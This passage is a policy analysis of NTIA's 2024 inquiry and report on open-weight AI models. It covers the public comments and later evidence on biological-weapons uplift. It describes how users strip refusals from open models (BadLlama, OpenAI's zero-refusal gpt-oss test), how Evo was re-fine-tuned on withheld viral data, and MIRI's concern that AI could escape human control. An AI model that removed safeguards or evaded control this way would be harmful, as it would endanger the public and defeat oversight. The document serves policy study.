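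This resembles the trial that Google suggested for the most capable models, and it also fails to account for users who strip out the safeguards. It does offer some protection against a leak like LLaMA's. If the first stage keeps the weights on the developer's servers, no outsider has a copy to leak, although someone might still steal one.

The Future of Life Institute is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. NTIA quoted it making the much milder point that systems people call "open" offer different levels of access, each with its own benefits and risks. Almost everyone in the inquiry agreed with this point, which is not a request for any particular policy.

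None of the requests in the table explicitly calls for a government license. MIRI came close, since it wanted the government to audit developers and block AI releases that were against the public interest, which would require an authority with the power to refuse them. It argued that developers "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public." Defenders of open weights could reply that the public has not consented to a few companies controlling the technology either. MIRI would presumably answer that people can correct a bad market later but cannot undo an extinction.

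Public Knowledge (2024), which is not one of the safety groups, included sections on rethinking software liability for AI models and on a "certification and testing safe harbor" for open ones. A safe harbor shields people from liability if they meet set conditions, so it could give developers a reason to test their models without forbidding anyone to publish weights. It would work best on companies with enough money to be worth suing, and would do little to deter an anonymous user who fine-tunes a model for crime.

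### Drawing the line by computing power

A rule for dangerous models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them, and the obvious candidate was the executive order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. MIRI considered the threshold adequate for deciding which developers should share safety information with the government, but doubted it would last, because better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months.

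At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in March 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25. A developer could then train an equally capable model and stay far below the threshold. MIRI proposed giving the regulator the power and the duty to change the threshold quickly, based on forecasts as well as the current state of the technology. MIRI admitted that this would help with gradual progress but not with a sudden breakthrough. Changing the threshold would also make planning harder for open developers, who might begin training a model before a change and finish after it.

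MIRI would have preferred to directly measure a model's ability to do dangerous things. Direct measurement is most clearly needed in biology, where even a small, specialized model can be worrying.

### The example of Evo

Evo is a biological design tool, a kind of AI model that helps scientists understand and design biological material. It works with DNA, RNA and proteins. NTIA explained that the language models behind chatbots mostly pass on existing information, whereas a design tool might create something new.

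The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, announced the AI model Evo on 27 February 2024 and made its weights public. As a precaution, Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month later, someone had fine-tuned Evo on data about the capsids of adeno-associated viruses, which do infect humans. Capsids are the protein shells that enclose a virus's genetic material. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

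The Evo case differs from *BadLlama*, in which Gade and colleagues removed a model's refusals to provide information it had already learned. With Evo, someone added knowledge that the developers had deliberately withheld. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the most appealing safeguards for open weights because it leaves nothing for a jailbreak to uncover, but the Evo case shows that a user who has the missing data can put it back.

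The research on adeno-associated viruses was probably ordinary medical work, since these viruses are not known to cause disease and gene therapists use their shells to carry genes into patients' cells. It does not show that anyone came closer to a weapon. Someone who intended harm would still need suitable data, the skill to use it, and a laboratory. NTIA pointed out that physically producing a pathogen after designing it also takes expertise and equipment.

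Johns Hopkins acknowledged that it knew of no published evaluation of how much Evo, or the protein design tool RFdiffusion, would help someone design a bioweapon. The few small studies in the field had not tested language models trained specifically on material such as the virology literature, or looked at what people could do by combining a language model with a design tool. This limited evidence fits its request to prepare export controls but not impose them yet.

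Evo has 7 billion parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order, as Johns Hopkins acknowledged. Export controls limited to that legal category would have missed the model Johns Hopkins used as its example. A better rule for biology would probably be based on a model's training data and capabilities. NTIA agreed that the discussion should include sufficiently capable biological tools of any size.

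Such a rule would also affect different people. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told NTIA that academic laboratories had developed most biological design tools and published them openly. Many academics lack the time, money and infrastructure to run a model as an online service. OpenAI could serve millions of users without releasing its weights, but a university group might have to choose between publishing its model and letting nobody use it.

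### Structured access and the problem of gatekeepers

Several of the safety groups thought structured access could preserve most of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights. Under structured access, as NTIA described it, someone decides who may run a model, who may fine-tune it and who may build it into a product. The public might get a chat window, a start-up a programming interface, and a vetted researcher permission to examine the model's internal calculations.

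The Transformative Futures Institute emphasized that structured access would let developers reach a wide range of users while still blocking harmful uses and testing for safety. RAND thought it would keep many of the benefits of open weights and reduce some of the risks. Barrett argued that independent evaluators need safe and protected access to a model, which is possible without letting everyone download it. MIRI wanted the government to pay for some of this access, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal program to give researchers computing power, data and software.

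Supporters of open release replied that structured access leaves gatekeepers in charge. Andreessen Horowitz argued that open models increase competition because they do not confine AI to "gatekeeper companies" with the most power or resources. CSET, which was less partisan, similarly observed that the original developer no longer controls access once people can download the weights, and that this may spread power in the industry. Public Knowledge warned that dominant companies often use their position as gatekeepers to shut out new competitors.

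A company that sells both a model and products based on it has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to serve start-ups that make competing products. NTIA noted that established firms may cut off access for a start-up that becomes a competitive threat. The company could call this a safety decision, and outsiders might have no way to check.

Researchers have a weaker case against restricting the weights. IBM told NTIA that safety evaluations are severely limited without "deep access", which includes access to the weights. But a structured access system can provide this, and MIRI specifically wanted researchers to study the internals of powerful models. A public body could grant access so that a company's critics would not need the company's permission, but that body would need a lot of money. According to NTIA, planners of the National AI Research Resource had requested $2.6 billion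 over six years, while Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024.

The government could also write the rules for access itself, an option NTIA listed among the possible restrictions. That would limit a company's power to favor its own products, but it would make the government a gatekeeper too. Officials would have to judge thousands of requests about a technology that changes every few months. An advantage of Barrett's proposal is that it treats structured access as a stage before publication, so the gatekeeper's power ends if all goes well. For models too dangerous ever to publish, the competition problem would remain, and governments would have to handle it another way, such as by requiring developers to serve customers on equal terms.

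### Groups concerned with present harm

Thorn told NTIA that people were already using "broadly shared and open source foundation models" to make sexual abuse images of children. It said offenders turned innocent pictures of a child into sexual ones, which let them blackmail more children because they no longer needed to trick a victim into sending a real image. It also said children used the technology to bully and harass classmates by making explicit pictures of them.

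These problems depend more on how cheap and easy the models are to use than on how advanced they are. A bully may be a teenager with no technical knowledge using an app that someone else built on an open model. Testing whether a model can help a skilled evaluator make a weapon would not detect this risk. A useful test would measure how easily someone could adapt an image model to make abusive pictures and check whether its training data contained such material.

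EPIC raised concerns about privacy and the quality of public information. On privacy, it said that it is difficult to make a model "unlearn" data. NTIA quoted its point that this difficulty was central to recent cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had required companies to delete AI models. Open weights make that remedy much weaker, because ordering a company to delete a model doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded.

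EPIC also sent NTIA its 2023 report *Generating Harms*, which covers political deepfakes and disinformation. The report describes a possible feedback loop in which people use AI to produce false content on a large scale, developers later collect that content as training data, and new models repeat it. A false story could then outlast the campaign that produced it. Closed models can also produce false content and learn from it, so this argument applies to all generative AI. Open weights would matter mainly if they greatly increased the volume of false content. EPIC did not conclude that weights should stay private. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its comment, EPIC thought widely available weights might lead to more independent evaluation and greater competition.

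Access Now, a global digital rights group, was similarly torn. It warned that "nefarious actors" could remove a model's safety features and use it to produce disinformation, harmful images and abusive language on a large scale. This is close to MIRI's argument about safeguards. But Access Now also asked NTIA to think broadly about how AI was consolidating the power of large technology companies, and about how models affect marginalized communities, including those in poorer countries. Keeping weights private would address the concern about misuse but might worsen these other problems.

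The ACLU, the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights focused on the decisions that AI systems make about people. They told NTIA that both "rudimentary and the most sophisticated" AI technologies were already affecting civil rights, safety and access to opportunities. The remedies they listed were audits, impact assessments, transparency and explainability (people's ability to find out why a system reached its decision).

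Open weights can both help and hinder such remedies. Outsiders can more easily examine a published model for bias. But a company can also fine-tune a model that its developer trained to avoid biased answers, undo that training, perhaps unintentionally, and use the result to assess loan applications. NTIA noted that federal civil rights law applies to the company either way. Enforcing that law, however, requires someone to discover what the company did.

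The three organizations thought that less concentrated markets could give marginalized communities more of a voice, but they doubted that open weights alone would create such markets.

### Disagreements between the two sets of groups

The groups that feared catastrophe and those that dealt with present harm both distrusted voluntary promises, but a law written to address one group's concerns might do little about the other's. If a bank used a small open-weight model to help decide who gets a loan, CAIP or MIRI would have no reason to oppose publishing its weights. The ACLU and its partners would want someone to audit the model, and publishing the weights might make the audit easier. A future model that treats every applicant fairly but can guide an amateur through making a pathogen could pass the same audit, even though publishing it might be a disaster.

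The concerns also differ in the size of the models involved. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models that people used to make child abuse images, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's size threshold for dual-use models. A rule that covered only the largest models would do almost nothing about the abuse images that concerned Thorn. On this point, the biosecurity experts at Johns Hopkins were closer to Thorn than to people who measured danger by computing power, since Evo was also below the threshold.

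The commenters also disagreed about whom to trust with a powerful model. The Transformative Futures Institute saw developer control as part of the solution, because a developer that keeps its weights can prevent misuse. Access Now and the civil rights groups considered control by a handful of large companies one of the dangers. Security think tanks worried that foreign rivals would build on American weights. The Future Society tried to combine several of these positions because it feared that overly strict rules would concentrate the market and make developers less accountable.

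Even so, Thorn's evidence supports the safety groups' argument better than most of the examples they used. With image generators, developers had already published models, users had got around the safeguards, other people had built easy-to-use tools on top, and nobody could take the models back. MIRI expected the same sequence with far more dangerous abilities, though whether that would happen depended on how capable future open-weight models became.

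## How the comments appear in the July 2024 report

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four months after the comment period closed. It advised the government to leave developers free to publish weights for now, while monitoring open-weight models and preparing to act. Many of the report's 286 endnotes quote the comments at length, so readers can check whose arguments NTIA used and where.

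### The three options

The report's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter compares three options. The government could restrict the availability of weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

NTIA listed several possible restrictions, including a ban on distributing the weights of certain models, export controls, licenses for firms that receive weights, and rules that would limit the public to a website or programming interface. The government could also require a staged release, or an agency could review a model's license before the developer published anything. The brief case for restrictions was that they might make it harder for malicious users to adapt a model, particularly one trained on biological data, and harder for rival countries to build on American research.

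The case against restricting open weights was longer. Restrictions would leave outsiders knowing less about advanced models and would slow research on safety and bias. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. NTIA expected narrow restrictions to have smaller drawbacks than broad ones, but warned that a rule with the wrong scope could miss important harms. Its example was sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, which people make with models far below the 10-billion-parameter threshold.

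Monitoring would require information from developers, hosting platforms and independent auditors about closed models as well as open ones. NTIA thought the government would need social, legal and economic expertise alongside technical staff, because the harm a model does depends partly on how people use it. Monitoring would give the government time to hire those people and let it respond to specific risks, while the public kept the benefits of open weights. The drawbacks were the cost to the government, the burden on companies, especially small ones, and the chance that compulsory disclosures would expose trade secrets. If the government did it badly, it could spend a lot of money without reducing the risks much.

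Accepting openness would leave industry and researchers to find and manage the risks themselves. Promoting it would add subsidies, purchasing rules or regulatory support. NTIA thought minimal government action would burden developers least, and that encouraging openness might help academics recover some of the role in AI research that they had lost to companies. But the government would then be poorly placed to understand new risks or develop defenses. If a future open-weight model created new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

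### What NTIA recommended

NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It did not find that the models were safe. In its summary of risks and benefits, NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast for anyone to determine whether the marginal risks exceeded the benefits.

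NTIA favored openness in response to that uncertainty, which could also have supported a cautious policy. Developers could keep publishing model weights while the government gathered evidence. NTIA said officials should consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". This puts the burden of proof on the people who propose limits, roughly as Bommasani and his co-signers wanted.

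One of NTIA's main reasons against a ban was that it would cut off evidence about the technology, which researchers and regulators get partly by studying published weights. This is a fair objection to a broad ban in 2024, but it would apply to a ban at any time, so it doesn't help decide when the evidence is strong enough to justify one.

The recommendation has three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should support research, encourage audits and, where appropriate, compel them. For each specific risk, it should keep a set of indicators that could give early warning.
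2. **Evaluate the evidence.** It should compare those indicators with thresholds it has set in advance, and track how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.
3. **Act if necessary.** It could restrict access to some models, or do something that doesn't involve the weights, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving filters against scam emails.

NTIA's recommendations were more demanding than the phrase "monitor, don't restrict" suggests. NTIA wanted the government to require audits of certain closed models where it had the authority, because the abilities of the best closed models are a good guide to what open-weight models will do later. The firmest new duty it proposed would therefore have fallen on developers that kept their weights private. NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights.

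The report also drew on the other two options, suggesting that subsidies could support open models and keeping restrictions available for future classes of model. It acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### Whose comments NTIA cited

The endnotes roughly indicate which commenters NTIA found useful. They cite 51 commenters a total of 143 times, counting each commenter once per endnote. These figures exclude the joint letter of 25 March, which appears in three endnotes, and the response from a federal cybersecurity agency.

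NTIA cited commenters under 52 names, but two of the names almost certainly refer to the same comment. It credited one passage to Caleb Withers and another to the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Withers worked when he submitted his comment.

The last column of the table covers endnotes 227 to 286, which support the policy options and the recommendation.

| Type of commenter | Commenters | Citations | Citations in the policy endnotes |
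|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 15 | 43 | 8 |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Technology policy and open-source nonprofits | 7 | 34 | 8 |
| Security think tanks | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| AI safety and biosecurity commenters | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Civil rights, privacy and child protection groups | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Academic and expert groups, and other individuals | 5 | 11 | 5 |
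| **Total** | **51** | **143** | **28** |

CDT has the most citations with 12, followed by RAND with 9 and Hugging Face with 8. Companies and industry groups together account for 41% of the total. Some commenters could fit in more than one row, so small differences between rows mean little.

The citations are more lopsided in the discussion of restrictions than in the totals. NTIA supported its case against restrictions with 12 citations of nine commenters, including Databricks, EleutherAI, CDT and the National Association of Manufacturers. It cited only one comment in favor of them, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and quoted the center's statement that nobody had published an evaluation of how much tools like Evo would help someone design a bioweapon.

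CAIP had asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, but NTIA cited its comment only for the estimate that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. NTIA did not cite MIRI.

The endnotes on monitoring, the option NTIA chose, also cite few comments. They cite Google once, IBM twice and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group once, all in support of practical points about how monitoring would work. NTIA cited no comment for the advantages of monitoring. The only comments cited in the 26 endnotes to the recommendation itself are RAND's, on what structured access usually looks like, and CDT's, on free speech.

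### Were the safety groups cited for facts or for proposals?

NTIA might have treated safety groups as a source of facts while ignoring what they wanted done. The 12 citations of AI safety and biosecurity commenters give some support to this idea. Eight are for facts, definitions or methods, such as the fine-tuning of Evo or the ease of removing safeguards. Four are for proposals:

- Anthony Barrett's plan for staged release;
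- his suggestion that independent researchers could get protected access to a model without publication of its weights;
- the Transformative Futures Institute's case for structured access;
- the Johns Hopkins center's request to prepare export controls.

The result depends heavily on Johns Hopkins, which has five of the 12 citations and could also be grouped with the security think tanks. Without it, four citations are for facts and three are for proposals, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

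NTIA also quoted the other commenters mostly for facts, definitions and general arguments, which further weakens the idea. The safety and biosecurity commenters account for about the same share of the policy endnotes (7%) as of all citations (8%), so NTIA did not drop them when it turned to policy. Their proposals had mixed results. Barrett's plan for staged release appears only as an example of what a restriction might look like. His suggestion about researchers fared better, because NTIA recommended that the government aim to give independent researchers access to certain closed models.

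The civil rights, privacy and child protection groups are more likely to have supplied facts and little else. NTIA cited the ACLU and its partners six times, EPIC three times, and Thorn and Access Now once each, but never in the policy endnotes. The groups described present harms in detail, and many of the remedies they wanted, such as audits and enforcement of civil rights law, had little to do with restricting model weights.

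A commenter's absence from those endnotes does not always mean that NTIA ignored its advice. NTIA cites the Open Technology Institute four times, never on policy, but the institute had mainly answered questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the main policy question was number 7.

Some citations also fit poorly with the sentences they are attached to. NTIA wrote that open weights could help projects in health care, conservation and other areas of public benefit, and for part of that claim it cited a remark by Withers about how developers build the best coding models. It cited the Johns Hopkins request about export controls to support a general statement that the effects of any specific use are uncertain.

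### What NTIA adopted, softened or declined

Comparing what commenters asked for with what NTIA wrote is more informative than counting citations. The table traces eight arguments from the questions in the request for comment to the final report.

| Question | Who argued what | Where it appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. How do the risks compare with those of closed models and other technology? | Bommasani and his co-signers, CDT, Meta and others: judge open weights by marginal risk. | The method for the whole analysis | Adopted, with a stricter test |
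| 2. Which risks are the most severe or likely? | Thorn: people already use open models to make sexual abuse images of children. | The chapter on risks to society | Adopted as a finding, but not as a reason to restrict weights |
| 2. Which risks are the most severe or likely? | MIRI: powerful autonomous AI could escape human control. | Mainly one endnote, which does not cite MIRI | Declined as too speculative to analyze |
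| 3. What are the benefits for competition? | Andreessen Horowitz: open models weaken gatekeepers. The ACLU and its partners: only if they can run at scale. | The chapter on competition | Softened to a benefit for companies that build on models |
| 5. Which tests and safeguards work? | The Future Society: make safeguards depend on test results. | Step one of the recommendation | Softened to testing some models before release, with no fixed consequence for failing |
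| 7. Should the government restrict publication? | CAIP: keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. | The option to restrict | Declined for the time being |
| 7. Should the government restrict publication? | Johns Hopkins: prepare export controls without imposing them. | The option to restrict, and step three | Softened to keeping restrictions possible, with no specific plan for export controls |
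| 8. Is a computing threshold useful in the long term? | MIRI, Google, Microsoft and Meta: computing power is an unreliable or short-lived guide to danger. | Step two | Adopted, with computing power as one of ten factors |

NTIA accepted advice about how to measure risk more readily than advice about how to act on the measurements. This fits its conclusion that the evidence was weak. The focus on measurement also made agreement easier, since groups that wanted restrictions and groups that opposed them could both support better measurements.

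NTIA took the supporters' concessions on competition seriously. Bommasani and his co-signers had written that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialized hardware. Mozilla had warned that large companies could profit from openness without contributing to the communities that made it possible. NTIA concluded that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the companies that train the most advanced models. It also listed a false impression of competition as a risk, because the public might see many products and not notice that a few firms still controlled the computing power.

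Loss of control got the least attention relative to its place in the executive order, which listed it as one of three example dangers. In an endnote to the glossary, NTIA called it an "as-yet speculative risk" on the grounds that AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. NTIA accepted part of MIRI's reasoning, noting that people can remove an open model's safeguards and run it with more permissions than its developer intended. But it concluded that the technology was too immature for a deeper discussion.

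NTIA gave the free-speech argument a more mixed reception. Chilson and Whitehair had argued that because weights "communicate information to a computer", people have a protected interest in publishing them. CDT and Mozilla made related arguments. NTIA listed the point among the disadvantages of restrictions but attributed it to "some commenters" and cited a legal article that disagreed. It then avoided the issue by recommending a legal and constitutional analysis before any restriction.

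### Did the comments cause the outcome?

A comment can match the report without having influenced it. GitHub opened its filing by saying that the consultation could help collect information now and create a framework for deciding later whether policy measures were needed. NTIA's recommendation was very close to this, but none of its four citations of GitHub are in the policy endnotes. NTIA may have taken the idea without credit. It is at least as likely that both arrived separately at an obvious compromise, particularly since NTIA had placed monitoring between a restrictive option and a hands-off one.

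The comments didn't introduce the idea of marginal risk to NTIA, because it was already in the agency's request for comments. By March, Davidson was calling its importance something "we have already learned", according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open Weight AI Models*. The 17 filings that later endorsed marginal risk may have strengthened NTIA's confidence in the idea. However, NTIA had been talking to outside groups since December, so some of the same people could have influenced the agency before they filed comments.

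The report's general balance was also visible when NTIA launched the inquiry. Davidson said then that open-weight models could "help unleash innovation" but that their accessibility "also poses serious risks". He hoped to promote both safety and innovation. An agency with that aim is unlikely to recommend a broad ban or no oversight at all.

Much of the monitoring plan probably came from NTIA's earlier work. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024, came from a separate inquiry into how outsiders can check developers' claims about their AI systems. That report called independent audits central to any system of accountability and recommended that the government require them as needed for high-risk models. The July report cites it in six endnotes, two of which support the advantages of monitoring, where NTIA cited no comments. These citations are the best evidence in the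 endnotes that the plan drew on a source other than the comments, at least for the parts about audits and transparency.

The report cites the academic paper by Kapoor and colleagues in 15 endnotes, more than it cites any commenter. Many commenters had co-written the paper or relied on it, so its influence on NTIA is hard to separate from theirs.

### What other agencies and the White House contributed

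The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a Department of Homeland Security agency that helps protect computer networks and infrastructure, sent NTIA a response in May 2024, well after the public deadline. In a later post about the response, CISA wrote that it saw "significant value" in open foundation models for cybersecurity, competition and innovation. It also urged developers to learn from the history of open-source software, which had prompted similar debates in the 1990s.

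In its response, CISA distinguished harms that the person running a model intends from harms that nobody intends, such as those caused by a security flaw in a model that a power company uses. Developers can reduce unintended harms by building in protections from the start. NTIA adopted this distinction and wrote that unintended harms are easier to prevent than deliberate misuse.

CISA went further, saying that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public cannot audit. NTIA quoted this in its endnotes but not in the main text. CISA's support may still have mattered, since NTIA would have found it harder to recommend open release if a security agency had objected. But CISA's argument applies better to accidental flaws than to deliberate misuse, because criminals can ignore or remove an open model's protections.

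The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, contributed less. Its technology staff published a post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, on 10 July, 20 days before NTIA's report. NTIA quoted the staff's view that the history of open-source software showed how open weights could increase innovation, competition and choice. NTIA had probably settled its main recommendation before the post appeared, so the post is better evidence that FTC staff and NTIA had similar views than that one persuaded the other.

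White House policy included reasons both for and against open weights. The *Economic Report of the President* (2024), which NTIA cited twice, warned that generative AI markets might be prone to having only a few companies, a concern that favored open weights. But the administration was also restricting exports of advanced chips to slow some countries' development of military AI, and NTIA acknowledged that those countries could partly avoid the restrictions by downloading American models. A recommendation to leave weights available while watching for danger fits both policies reasonably well. NTIA was also writing for a president whose order had named substantial benefits and security risks.

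NTIA presented its recommendation as part of a long tradition of government support for wide access to digital technology. When discussing the hands-off option, it cited a 1997 Clinton administration policy that encouraged the internet industry to regulate itself where appropriate.

Davidson's career is another possible explanation, though a person's former employers are weak evidence of why an agency made a particular decision. Before leading NTIA, he held senior posts at Mozilla and New America, the parent of the Open Technology Institute. Mozilla and the Open Technology Institute both filed comments that favored openness, and his earlier jobs may have made him more receptive to their arguments. But the citations show little sign of favoritism. NTIA cited Mozilla six times and the Open Technology Institute four times, compared with nine times for RAND, and it often used Mozilla's comment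 for warnings about the limits of openness.

### What officials said about their reasons

Neither Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo nor Davidson credited a particular comment in the statements NTIA (2024) released with the report. Raimondo spoke of maximizing the promise of AI while minimizing its risks. Davidson said the government had a key role in supporting AI development and in building the capacity to understand new risks. They described the policy more than they explained how NTIA arrived at it.

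In the report, NTIA said it based its findings in large part on the comments and its meetings, but it attributed its recommendation of a monitoring framework to the limits of its evidence and of its size threshold, which left out many capable models, "along with other factors". It also considered marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify, even if someone could perfectly predict what future models would be able to do.

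That reasoning came partly from the comments. NTIA credited Johns Hopkins with the example of Evo, a model below the size threshold. Someone had fine-tuned Evo on viral data only after NTIA published its request. The Johns Hopkins comment very probably changed the content of the report.

NTIA found other evidence on its own. Its main example of a small model outperforming a large one was Llama 3 8B, which beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, after the comment period closed.

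The comments most likely shaped the report's details more than its direction. They provided examples, showed NTIA which claims were in dispute and gave it public support for an approach it was already inclined to take. The published documents can't rule out a larger effect. Early drafts or internal emails could show, for instance, that NTIA had planned to recommend export controls until it read the comments.

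### How people received the report

NTIA's announcement made the report sound more favorable to openness than it was. Its headline said that the agency "Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and Raimondo described the report as "embracing openness". The announcement omitted the uncertainty about whether the benefits exceeded the risks.

A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) was more restrained. Its headline mentioned monitoring and "Not Mandating Restrictions", but it described the advice as leaving the weights of "currently available systems" unrestricted. Restricting those weights would have achieved little because people already had copies. The full report left open the harder decision about models that developers had not yet released.

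Among supporters of open models, Mozilla welcomed the report and Public Knowledge praised it. Neither had opposed all government action, so they could easily accept a plan to gather more evidence.

Commenters who wanted limits fared worse, but they got some of what they asked for. NTIA largely granted one of CAIP's two main requests, which was for better forecasting. Johns Hopkins got a commitment in principle to keep restrictions available, as well as a sample plan for responding if AI made weapons easier to build. MIRI wanted developers to be confident that a model was safe before they published its weights, but NTIA did not ask for anything that strict.

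NTIA agreed with Thorn about the facts. It found that open models increased the risk of sexual abuse images compared with both closed models and older technology, and it expected the threat to grow. But its remedies were much less definite. It listed better content moderation and resources for victims among measures the government might consider.

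## How much risk open weights add

In 2024, NTIA found that no existing model helped people make weapons more than the internet already did. It called the added risk of cyberattack unclear and concluded that open models had worsened the problem of sexual abuse images. It lacked the evidence to decide about future models. Newer evidence has made much of what it wrote about weapons and cyberattack out of date.

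### Weapons: the 2024 finding and the RAND experiment

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, provided extra help ("uplift") with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what public information on the internet offers. A future model might provide such help if its developer trained it on confidential weapons-related data, or if it were much better at multi-step reasoning.

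For evidence on biological weapons, NTIA cited a RAND experiment. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks writing an attack plan.

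Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers took the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores as each plan's "viability" score, so a plan had to be good in both respects to score well.

| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
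| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and no plan was good enough to carry out. But with so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

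Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. An extra team skilled at getting around safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed its success in biology to careful reading of the academic literature. Only four experts scored that team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

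The result is especially hard to apply to open weights because the experiment partly measured the effect of refusals, which users can remove from an open-weight model. Model A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to ordinary web searches. Model B was more willing to answer, but its users lost time checking its answers. The experiment also tested models from summer 2023, a year before NTIA's report, and covered only planning, not laboratory work. In March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such findings "should not be considered conclusive".

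Brent and McKelvey (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all of them gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They argued that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. One of the three models was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released a week before NTIA's report, so if they are right, NTIA's finding was already out of date when it was published.

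Their evidence has a different weakness from Mouton and colleagues'. It consists of conversations with models and doesn't compare people who had a model with people who didn't. The two closed models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also gave accurate guidance, so the result supports concern about AI in general more than concern about open weights.

### Stronger closed models and stronger safeguards

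In 2025, leading developers began to treat their own models as possibly dangerous in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes several of their statements. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make biological weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google warned that within months a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the level Google defines as critical.

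Anthropic's protections include software that screens content in real time, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Meta claimed that its closed model Muse Spark refused 98% of requests about biological weapons.

These decisions were precautions and don't prove that a model had helped a novice make anything, but test scores had risen a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Models also outperformed PhD-level experts on UK AISI's laboratory troubleshooting tests.

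Developers can't enforce the new safeguards once a model's weights are public. If the screening works on closed models, an open-weight model can add risk even when it is less capable than the best closed model, as long as it is capable enough to help an attacker.

### OpenAI's tests of deliberately altered models

OpenAI tried to measure this risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company's researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b with a refusal rate close to zero, while largely preserving its abilities. They also trained it to do better at biology and gave it a web browser.

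The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, which measured tacit knowledge, and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China.

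OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group concluded the altered model fell short of this level. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

The study is much more useful for judging open weights than tests of a model that still refuses harmful requests. OpenAI had an interest in releasing its model, but SecureBio's tests offer some outside support for its conclusion. The method may have overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not alter the competing open-weight models the same way.

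The tests could equally have underestimated what an attacker might achieve. The researchers acknowledged that more training data, better software around the model, or restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the scores. o3 was also a fairly lenient benchmark, since OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High capability.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The best open and closed models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued.

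### Open-weight models and biology in 2026

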